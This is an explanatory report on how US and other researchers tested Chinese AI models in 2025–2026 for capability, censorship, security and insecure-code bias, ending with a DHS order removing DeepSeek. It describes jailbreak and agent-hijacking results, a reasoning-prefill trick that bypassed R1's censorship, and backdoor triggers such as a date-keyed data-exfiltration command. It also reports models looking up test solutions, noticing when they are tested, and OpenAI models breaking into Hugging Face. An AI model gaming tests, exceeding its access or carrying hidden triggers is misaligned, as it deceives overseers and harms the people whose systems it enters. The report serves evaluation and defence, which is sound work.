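Hartford also asked why CAISI had left out open models such as Meta's Llama and France's Mistral, which was his best objection. Llama had done nearly as badly as R1 in Cisco's jailbreak test, and if it had also done badly in CAISI's test, it would have been hard to blame China for the fault. Mistral would have allowed a comparison with a foreign model from a friendly country. MeriTalk pointed out that CAISI had also left out Grok, from the American company xAI, although Grok had produced misinformation and hateful language.

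Hartford suggested that DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak because the company had spent less on safety training. That fits DeepSeek's published account of R1's safety training, which was brief. If Hartford is right, the weakness would also be fairly easy to fix. Ticong reported that the Chinese company Huawei and Zhejiang University had made a version of R1 that, by Huawei's account, blocked nearly all common threats.

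Nationality could still matter indirectly. For example, Chinese regulators might press developers to work on political content more than on bioweapons, which would create a pattern across many Chinese models. Testing one Chinese company couldn't reveal such a pattern, but CAISI's later reports covered two more Chinese companies.

### The later reports

The table sets out what each evaluation measured.

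| Chinese models | Published | Capability | Agent hijacking | Safeguards | CCP narratives | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 30, 2025 | 13 benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 12, 2025 | Eight benchmarks | No | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 1, 2026 | Nine benchmarks | No | No | No | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | July 17, 2026 | Nine benchmarks | Yes | Cyber and biology | No | No |
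| Kimi K3 | July 23, 2026 | Cyber only | No | Noted during the cyber tests | No | No |

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at that time, though only modestly better than V3.1. On the narrative test, its answers agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its score in Chinese was close to that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

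CAISI had enlarged its set of questions and talking points since testing V3.1, and it warned readers not to compare these percentages with V3.1's much lower 12% and 5%. The gap between languages is safer to interpret, because it comes from one model and one test. A Chinese reader would find Kimi K2 Thinking heavily censored, while an American reader, whom Congress was trying to protect, would see much less censorship. Moonshot may have trained the model to behave differently in Chinese, or the model may have learned official positions from Chinese text that censors had already filtered, and either would produce the same score.

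The next evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, measured only capability and cost, with no narrative test (CAISI, 2026). CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it considered close enough in ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% less expensive to 41% more. This reversed the finding for the previous generation of models, when Lutnick had presented DeepSeek's higher costs as part of America's lead.

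CAISI also left safeguards out of that report. *Security Stress Test*, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, found that low-skilled attackers got past V4 Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every dangerous subject it tested. A buyer who read only CAISI's report would have learned that V4 Pro was cheap and somewhat behind the frontier, but not that its safeguards were easy to bypass.

### The eight-month estimate

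CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. People quote this figure widely in arguments about the AI race, and it depends on a statistical method borrowed from school and psychological testing, called item response theory. The method treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. It gives every model a capability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

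probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its capability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates capability and difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. A model that solves hard tasks gets more credit than one that solves only easy tasks, and CAISI can compare models even when some have not taken every test.

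CAISI then converted capability to a points scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for when American models had reached V4 Pro's level and found a match in GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

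DeepSeek's own results differed from CAISI's. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI replied that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than picking them for their results. It had also used two benchmarks with private tasks, so that a developer could not have trained on the answers. This is a good defence against the charge of cherry-picking, and it explains why CAISI keeps some tests private, which Hartford had called advocacy. However, outsiders can't check those tests.

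The eight-month estimate depends on how CAISI weighted the subjects. It gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI tested V4 Pro's abstract reasoning with only one benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, which therefore counted as much as three mathematics contests together. V4 Pro scored 46% on it, against 79% for GPT-5.5. CAISI also used only one benchmark for hacking, and it ran some of the tasks and estimated the results of the rest. V4 Pro scored 32% on that benchmark, against 71% for GPT-5.5. The two models scored nearly the same in mathematics, so V4 Pro is much less than eight months behind in that subject, though it may be more than eight months behind in hacking.

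The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputed the trend in CAISI's chart, which seemed to show a widening gap, whereas an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady one. The Decoder added that CAISI probably had its own political agenda. Lutnick's statements make that suspicion reasonable, but outside evidence supports CAISI's estimate of the gap's size more than the claim that the gap was growing. Epoch AI, an independent research group, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

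CAISI partly dealt with this in its next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by drawing a band around each trend line to show which other lines would also fit the data. The report covers a model released in June 2026 by the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. CAISI matched the model's general ability with GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and its hacking ability with Opus 4.6, which was four months old. This one model had shortened the gap by two months, or by four if measured by hacking ability.

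### GLM-5.2 and hijacking

GLM-5.2 is the most useful case for deciding whether DeepSeek's security problems came from being Chinese. None of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks CAISI tried worked on it. When CAISI used an automated system to find new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models tested, though not as long as the closed American ones. It was much harder to hijack than DeepSeek's models, even though its developer, Z.ai, is subject to the same National Intelligence Law and, unlike DeepSeek when it released R1, is on a US government blacklist.

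GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 plainly malicious requests CAISI wrote, such as requests for help with sabotage, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working software exploit without an openly criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so they may have been of little use.

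CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with external filters switched on. It ran the Chinese models without added filters, as someone who downloads them would. This fairly represents what an attacker would face in each case, but it mixes the effects of a model's training with those of its maker's service. CAISI acknowledged that the companies' own services might have given different results. All the named American models in these security tests were closed, and all the Chinese ones had open weights, so the tests, like the 2025 hijacking comparison, can't separate the effects of nationality and openness. To do that, CAISI would need to include an American open-weight model and a closed Chinese one.

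Openness matters more in the long run for safeguards. CAISI warned that people who have a model's weights can remove its refusal behavior, so CAISI's results are only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. The same would be true of gpt-oss or Llama.

### Kimi K3 and the joint test with Britain

For the next model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, CAISI worked with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Moonshot released K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. CAISI and UK AISI published their first results on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

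They first tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a benchmark with 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches in building an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

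The second test was a 32-step attack on a practice company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had finished it in six and seven out of ten.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The test network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route through it, so real companies should be harder to break into. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

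The American models showed more dangerous abilities than Kimi K3 in these tests, but the institutes had switched off the American models' outside safeguards to measure the most the models could do. A criminal using the public versions would have to get past those safeguards and avoid the companies' monitoring. With Kimi K3's weights, the criminal could work in private and make as many attempts as the hardware allowed. Kimi K3 could therefore pose the greater risk if the American safeguards work well enough, but this test did not measure how well they work.

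After investigating Chinese models in 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee wrote in their November report that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, had identified a Zhipu model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. Kimi K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2 in July, so the committees were probably describing a newer Zhipu model. An unnamed American developer had reported in September that Zhipu's latest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its maker had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees concluded that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in hacking.

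They also pointed to breaches that autumn at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. Public reports said the attacker had used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is a serious argument about capability and open weights, and it would apply equally to a Swedish model with the same abilities.

### Testing without the narrative test

CAISI published no CCP narrative scores for V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and gave no reason for leaving them out. The omission is easy to explain for Kimi K3, since the two institutes had a week and were looking only at hacking. That explanation fits GLM-5.2 less well, because its report runs to 21 pages and includes tests of security, cyber safeguards and biology. CAISI may have decided that hacking had become the more urgent problem, or it may have tested for narratives and not published the results.

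The change made the reports more useful to someone who doesn't care where a model comes from. A bank in Brazil could use the GLM-5.2 results to decide whether to let the model read its email, and could apply the same standard to an American model. The narrative score would have been less relevant to the bank. Omitting that score is a loss for a newspaper or a school, because political slant is a fault in a model that explains history, and CAISI was one of the few bodies measuring it.

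CAISI still grouped its results by nationality, with one trend line for American models and one for Chinese models. Its GLM-5.2 report defines a frontier model as one more capable than any earlier model from developers in the same country. A Chinese model can therefore be at the frontier while several American models are better, and a French model does not appear at all. This is a sensible way to measure a race between two countries, but it is less helpful for measuring danger, because a model months behind the American frontier may still be able to break into a company's computer systems.

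In the same report, CAISI judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out, even though China was behind in the comparison by country. For misuse, whether anyone can download a model is more informative than its country of origin, because users can remove the safeguards from models they download.

None of the five evaluations tested for misalignment. CAISI came close in a small piece of other work, a check of its records of the Cybench hacking exercises, where the models that misbehaved were American. CAISI reported that GPT-5 had looked up solutions on the internet three times and OpenAI's o3 once, while the DeepSeek and Alibaba models never had. Four cases are too few to rank the two countries' models, and a weaker model might be worse at finding the answers. Tests of this kind are also getting harder to trust for Chinese models.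 Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing that they were being tested to noticing nearly as often as American ones.

The most serious known case of this sort in 2026 also involved American models. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, the American company that hosts most of the open-weight models discussed here. Sherman (2026) noted in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a Chinese open-weight model had helped with the defence.

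## Experiments on whether Chinese origin leaves traces in a model

CAISI compared a few Chinese models with a few American ones, which made it hard to tell whether the differences came from nationality or something else. Other researchers have tried more direct experiments, such as running R1's weights on their own machines or changing only the country named in a request.

Researchers can check whether a downloaded model censors its answers, writes worse code for certain people, responds to a hidden trigger or behaves in ways nobody intended. They can't learn from the weights where DeepSeek stores its users' chats or whether Beijing could give it orders, because those are facts about the company.

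### Censorship in R1's weights

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate political censorship from ordinary safety refusals. If most models refuse a request, as they do with bomb-making instructions, the refusal probably has little to do with China. The researchers therefore looked for questions that R1 censored but American models accepted.

They began with a public set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them, because many asked for help with something harmful. Webster had counted the same number of prompts as censored, and the House committee's 85% figure came from that count. If these are the same prompts, an American model would have refused most of the questions behind that figure. R1, however, often replied with a patriotic speech instead of a safety refusal.

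For their own set, the researchers collected 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and used them to define 96 sensitive categories. They took most of their questions from Reddit and Twitter and dropped any that one of three American models flagged as harmful. They kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. In 97.3% of these, R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, and in the rest it refused.

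That set can't show how often R1 censors, because the researchers kept only the questions it had censored. To measure the rate, they had another model write 30 new direct questions for each category. R1 censored every question in 66 of the 96 categories and more than 90% of the questions in 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's economic campaign that led to a famine.

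The censorship was also easy to avoid. Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to summarise and translate the deleted articles, along with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and saw no censorship. R1 would probably refuse to answer a student's question about Tiananmen Square but summarise an article about it that the student pasted in.

The researchers also translated the 10,030 questions, which they had selected because R1 censored them in English. R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. The selection made the English rate 100%, so these figures don't show that R1 censors more in English than in Chinese. Random variation between runs can't explain much of the drop in Korean and Farsi, since R1 still censored almost every question in Chinese. DeepSeek may have done most of its political training in Chinese and English.

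The American security company CrowdStrike asked the full R1 model to write software for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 refused 45% of the time. Before refusing, R1 often wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning, sometimes with pieces of code. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights with no outside filter, so R1 must have learned this behaviour in training.

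### What the hosted service adds

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) measured the gap between R1's reasoning and its answers more systematically, but used R1 on DeepSeek's own servers. The researchers asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics that Chinese censors had suppressed. The service blocked four prompts with an error message and returned a blank for eight. For another 72 topics, about 11%, R1's reasoning contained the topic's key words but its answer used none of them. This never happened with the 20 comparison topics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

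Naseh's team found high censorship rates in the full R1 and almost no censorship in the distilled models, so Qiu and colleagues were mistaken to attribute their own low rate partly to Naseh's team having tested distilled models. The two teams' definitions of censorship probably explain more of the difference. Naseh's team counted a stock patriotic answer as censored. Under Qiu's method, an answer declaring that Taiwan has always belonged to China could count as uncensored because it contains the word "Taiwan".

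Alibaba's QwQ-32B, another Chinese reasoning model, shows more clearly how much censorship a hosted service can add. When Naseh and colleagues ran it locally on the 10,030 questions, it clearly refused only 13, though it may have slanted some of its other answers. Alibaba's own web version was much stricter. Alibaba had apparently put most of its censorship in the service, while DeepSeek had also put a great deal in the weights. A buyer who knew only that both models were Chinese could not have predicted this difference.

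### Whether copying or retraining removes the censorship

DeepSeek's V3 censored 13.4% of the same questions. R1 and V3 share a base model, so most of R1's censorship probably came from later training rather than from the base model's training text. The six smaller models DeepSeek distilled from R1 censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the questions.

A newer experiment had a similar result. The San Francisco company CTGT trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek's V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and one not. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the copy did not pick up the censorship. DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the copy described "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models, and it built the copy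 for financial work, so the copy's training data may have contained little about politics.

Distillation can pass on censorship if the training data includes it. Naseh's team added a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 examples and trained a small model on the set. With ten such answers, the model censored 82% of new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. Its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed, so a buyer who looked only at those scores would not have noticed the censorship. However, the model also began to skip its reasoning on unrelated science questions.

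Users can get past R1's censorship without retraining the model. Naseh and colleagues started R1's reasoning for it with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them if necessary. R1 then gave full answers to 97.9% of the questions it had censored.

The American search company Perplexity removed the censorship from the weights instead. It identified about 300 censored topics and retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering them, producing a model called R1 1776. The new model censored none of the 10,030 questions, but it may have become less accurate. Naseh's team had two OpenAI models compare its answers to 600 questions with those the team's own method had obtained from the original R1. One rated the original more accurate 58% of the time, and the other 62.5%. The comparison needs repeating, because the judges were AI models and the researchers were defending their own method. A model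 that no longer refuses can give false answers instead, as when R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests, which he was not.

### Changing only the country in a question

For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. In Chinese, the Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, and DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time. The American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

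The gap between the two groups narrowed on less sensitive questions, so general caution or poor quality can't fully explain it. Chinese training text can't fully explain it either, because each model's refusal rate differed less between English and Chinese than between the two groups. Pan and Xu suspect regulation but acknowledge that their study can't prove it.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, keeping the request the same and changing only whether it was set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. The four Chinese models refused 86% of requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in the invented country. Moonshot's Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but would not help with the same petition in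 Chinese cities.

The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests to organise people, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. Political scientists have found a similar pattern in Chinese internet censorship, which tolerates much criticism but suppresses collective action. General safety training is unlikely to have produced this pattern by accident.

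The four American models in the test refused 23% of requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign democracy, so they too treated China as a special case, though much less strongly. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether refusals came from the models' weights or the companies' filters. Their broader comparison of political requests with other harmful ones was also inconclusive, because the gap disappeared when they left out two permissive American models.

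The Chinese models changed the subject or sent the user to official channels in 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% of those in English. A test that counts only refusals would therefore miss some of the censorship that Chinese readers encounter.

### Insecure code

CrowdStrike's main experiment tested for a more practical danger, insecure code. CrowdStrike gave R1 50 programming tasks, pairing each with 121 descriptions of the customer that were irrelevant to the task, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It ran each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts in all. An AI judge rated the security of the code. A person checked 85 of the answers and found that the judge had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

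The share of R1's code that was vulnerable rose from 19% with no customer described to 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline. CrowdStrike described the effect as an increase of up to 50%, which is also relative to the baseline, though some readers might take it to mean that half the code was unsafe.

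Each description produced only 250 answers, so the Tibet result was 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If CrowdStrike chose its most striking example from 121, luck probably made the effect look larger than it is. But CrowdStrike also reported statistically significant effects for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, so the general finding doesn't depend on this example.

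In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community. R1 wrote a working site with a login form, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested emergent misalignment as an explanation, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in others. DeepSeek's political training might have taught R1 to associate Uyghurs with something bad, and mentioning them might then lower the quality of its output.

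The results look more like a side effect than sabotage. A saboteur would want a particular flaw to appear reliably, but R1's code passed the judge nearly three times out of four even for the customer in Tibet. The words that made the code worse were words Chinese censors watch for, not words that would identify a valuable American target. A saboteur who cared most about deniability might accept only a small increase in ordinary mistakes, and measuring the code can't rule that out.

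CrowdStrike found the same bias, often stronger, in a distilled model built on Meta's Llama, though Naseh's team had found that this model almost never censored its answers. R1 may have passed on its associations through the training examples it wrote, even though it passed on very few refusals. Researchers could repeat the experiment on R1 1776, Perplexity's version of R1 with the censorship removed. If the code improved, DeepSeek's political training would be the likely cause of the bias.

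In May 2026 the American defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton reported a similar effect in Chinese models that were told they were working for US government employees. According to Fox News, Qwen's code had 130% more vulnerabilities with this prompt than with a general one, MiniMax's had 20% more, DeepSeek's had 5% more, and Kimi's had about the same number. The OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) identifies the versions as Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5.

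All four companies are subject to the same Chinese laws, so nationality alone can't explain why one model got much worse and another didn't change. Booz Allen used the models online, so its results might reflect the hosted services as well as the weights. A 130% increase is also hard to judge without the starting rate, since it could mean 23 flaws instead of 10 or 230 instead of 100.

Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, objected that the prompts were unnatural because a real official would be unlikely to tell a coding model that he worked for the FBI. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, found the study credible and pointed out that a licence notice in the files a coding agent reads might contain the same information. But he considered a deliberate trigger "pretty implausible" and thought the difference in security was probably small in practice.

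### Hidden triggers

A deliberate version of this behaviour would be a backdoor in the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such a backdoor as an instruction that a model learns in training, to do something the attacker chose whenever its input contains a certain phrase. Anthropic's researchers trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt gave a particular year, which showed that such backdoors are possible.

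*SilentCall* (2026) describes a similar attack on AI agents. The researchers trained an open-weight agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one copy had a 2026 date and an extra command that sent data out. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, however, the agent sent data out even without the 2026 date, so an attacker who uses too many risks exposing the backdoor.

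Someone who downloads R1 gets the weights but not the training data, so they can't look for poisoned examples. *ToxScreen* (2026) sets up a test of detection methods under these conditions. Some of its poisoned models could be detected because they had unusual scores on truthfulness tests or became easy to jailbreak. The second sign is of little use with R1, because its safeguards were weak anyway.

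Microsoft has built a scanner that tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from a model's weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that R1 contains a backdoor. If the scanner worked equally well on R1, a clean result would cut that to about 1.3%. But the largest model in Microsoft's tests had 14 billion parameters, and R1 has 671 billion. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context or that an attacker has designed to evade it.

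Nobody has publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in a major Chinese model. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI model* (2026) attributes this finding to reporting by Viola Zhou for Rest of World, and Albergotti also found no solid evidence of one. The security company HiddenLayer examined R1 and found no country-specific backdoor, according to Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?*. Anyone has been able to inspect R1 since January 2025, and a security company that found a backdoor would become famous, so the lack of a discovery is some evidence that R1 doesn't have one. It is weaker evidence against a well-hidden trigger, which current tools might not find.

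### Misalignment

There is less evidence on whether Chinese models are more misaligned than American ones. DeepSeek's own safety tests in the Nature paper don't answer this, because they measured how often R1 gave unsafe answers to users, which depends mainly on safeguards. CrowdStrike's hypothesis is more relevant because, if it is right, political training required by China's rules could unintentionally make a model worse at unrelated work.

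In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested misalignment directly, along with honesty, jailbreaks and dangerous knowledge. He compared Kimi K3 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and two American models. He also ran K3 on Moonshot's service and from its published weights on another company's servers, which is a good way to look for the effects of hosting. But K3 used its reasoning mode and a filter only in the first set-up, and either could cause a difference in the results. The audit also can't show whether nationality causes misalignment, because it covered only two models from each country.

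### Slant in American models

American chatbots repeat Chinese government positions too. In June 2025, the American Security Project's *Evidence of CCP Censorship, Propaganda in U.S. LLM Responses* found that ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and DeepSeek's R1 all gave at least some answers in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Briefly's *Top AI models parrot Chinese propaganda, report finds* said that, among the American chatbots, Copilot was the most likely to endorse party talking points and Grok was more critical of them. When the investigators asked in Chinese about June 4, 1989, only ChatGPT called it a massacre. Some of the other evidence was weaker. For example, the investigators objected to answers that described the killings without naming the killers, but such answers might reflect ordinary caution.

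In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a likely source of some of this slant. They searched the Chinese part of a public training set for long passages that matched news scripted or selected by the Chinese state. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Commercial models could also complete some distinctive phrases from state media, so their developers had probably trained them on the same material.

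To test the effect, the researchers further trained Meta's Llama 2 on state-scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original had answered that China was an autocracy, but the retrained version answered that it was not and cited "people's democracy".

*State Media Influences LLM Responses* also covers GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. Bilingual judges found the Chinese-language answers about China more favourable than the English ones 75.3% of the time. For other countries the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. An American company's model can therefore pick up some of Beijing's views just from training on Chinese text, and banning Chinese models would not prevent it. Such training is unlikely to explain most of R1's stock patriotic answers, since V3 gave far fewer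 of them.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, found a related problem in ten commercial models, most of them American (Fortune, 2026). The models refused 34% of requests to write political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws, such as China and Saudi Arabia, compared with 14% for freer countries. The researchers made these requests from Australia, where those laws don't apply.

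The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on three international conflicts and told them to cite their sources. FDD (2026) found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of the responses. This figure is easy to misread, because only one of the conflicts involved China and the most common sources included Al Jazeera as well as China Daily. A response can also cite a state-backed outlet without agreeing with it.

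*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models in six languages for refusals and missing information when asked about political figures. It found some censorship in all three groups, mostly tailored to the developer's home audience. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compared R1 with Grok. Grok's slant reflects a private company's choices rather than a legal duty, but only testing both models would show which is more slanted on a given subject.

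### Which claims the tests can settle

Even a perfect test showing that R1 writes worse code for Uyghurs would not show whether someone at DeepSeek intended it to. Users would also have to test DeepSeek's next model separately.

| Claim | Status | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| R1's weights censor political questions | Found | Retraining removed it, and QwQ-32B's weights refused very little |
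| Chinese models treat requests about China differently | Found | American models do so too, but less often |
| Politically sensitive words make R1's code less secure | Found | The effect is modest and its cause unknown |
| A major Chinese model contains a deliberate backdoor | Not found | Current tools could miss a well-hidden one |
| Chinese models are more misaligned than American ones | Not found | Researchers have made few direct comparisons |
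| DeepSeek meant R1 to write insecure code for some groups | Tests cannot settle | Evidence of intent would have to come from inside the company |
| Beijing will order changes to a future model | Tests cannot settle | Users can test a new model only after its release |

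## The 2026 order removing DeepSeek from US civilian agencies

In July 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). Under the act, officials can exclude a supplier because of what someone might do through its products, so Mullin did not have to show that DeepSeek's models contained a backdoor or that the Chinese government had ever asked for anyone's data.

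### How an exclusion order works

FASCSA grew out of the 2017 directive that removed Kaspersky from federal networks, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. FASCSA gave the government a standing procedure for such cases and created the Federal Acquisition Security Council to handle the first stage.

The council assesses a supplier, consults the intelligence agencies about the threat and decides whether to recommend action. Under a 2021 rule described by National Law Review, a recommendation must include the information and analysis that the deciding official needs. The council must also notify the supplier, which then has 30 days to object.

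The council can't exclude anyone itself. Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain* explains that the decision belongs to the director of national intelligence for intelligence agencies, the defence secretary for the military, and the homeland security secretary for civilian agencies. An exclusion order stops agencies from buying a product, and a removal order requires them to remove copies they already have. The supplier can challenge either order before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

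The orders also bind contractors. Under the standard contract clause, a contractor may not supply a banned product to the government or use one to carry out the contract, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. Contractors must also check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders. An accounting firm that used a banned chatbot to summarise files for a Treasury audit would break the rule, even if the Treasury had never bought the chatbot. National Law Review notes that the rules don't define "use", so contractors have to guess how indirect a use must be to fall outside the ban. Officials have since streamlined the requirements and moved them to another part of the procurement regulations, according to a notice from OPM, the government's personnel office.

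The first order under the act was against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company. The director of national intelligence barred intelligence agencies from buying Acronis products and ordered the agencies to remove them from their systems. The order took effect on July 11, 2025, and has no end date, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). It became public only in September. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) reports that it covers everything Acronis and its affiliates produce, under any business name.

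The public entry directed readers to a notice on JWICS, the intelligence agencies' top-secret network, which most contractors can't access. The act's first target was a company from Switzerland, which is not a foreign adversary under American law, so officials had already shown that they could use the act against a company from a friendly country.

### From intelligence systems to civilian agencies

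Congress acted against DeepSeek before Mullin did. A law passed in December 2025 targeted its use in the intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to TechCrunch reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). That description fits the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which Congress passed that month as part of the annual defence authorization act. The law did not cover the ordinary computers that civilian agencies use to process visas, grants and tax returns.

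Mullin's order, dated July 24, 2026, covers computers at civilian agencies such as the Treasury, State and Justice departments, but exempts their national security systems and systems that handle compartmented intelligence. He issued it after reviewing a recommendation from the council. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on October 20.

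The Korea Times reported that the order names Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co. It also covers the company's affiliates. Agencies must immediately stop buying their products and remove them from lists of approved products and from online marketplaces. They must also remove the products they already have or ask for an exception. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, but companies with federal contracts must not use it in that work.

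An agency that wants an exception must apply in writing within 60 days and give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical part of its mission. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides whether to grant it. If the 60 days ran from July 24, they ended on September 22, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. DHS also encouraged agencies to watch for unusual network traffic and for data leaving their systems until they finished the removal.

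CAISI is part of a civilian department, so it would presumably need an exception to keep testing DeepSeek's models on its own computers. It would have to argue that testing was critical to its mission or in the national interest, which should not be difficult.

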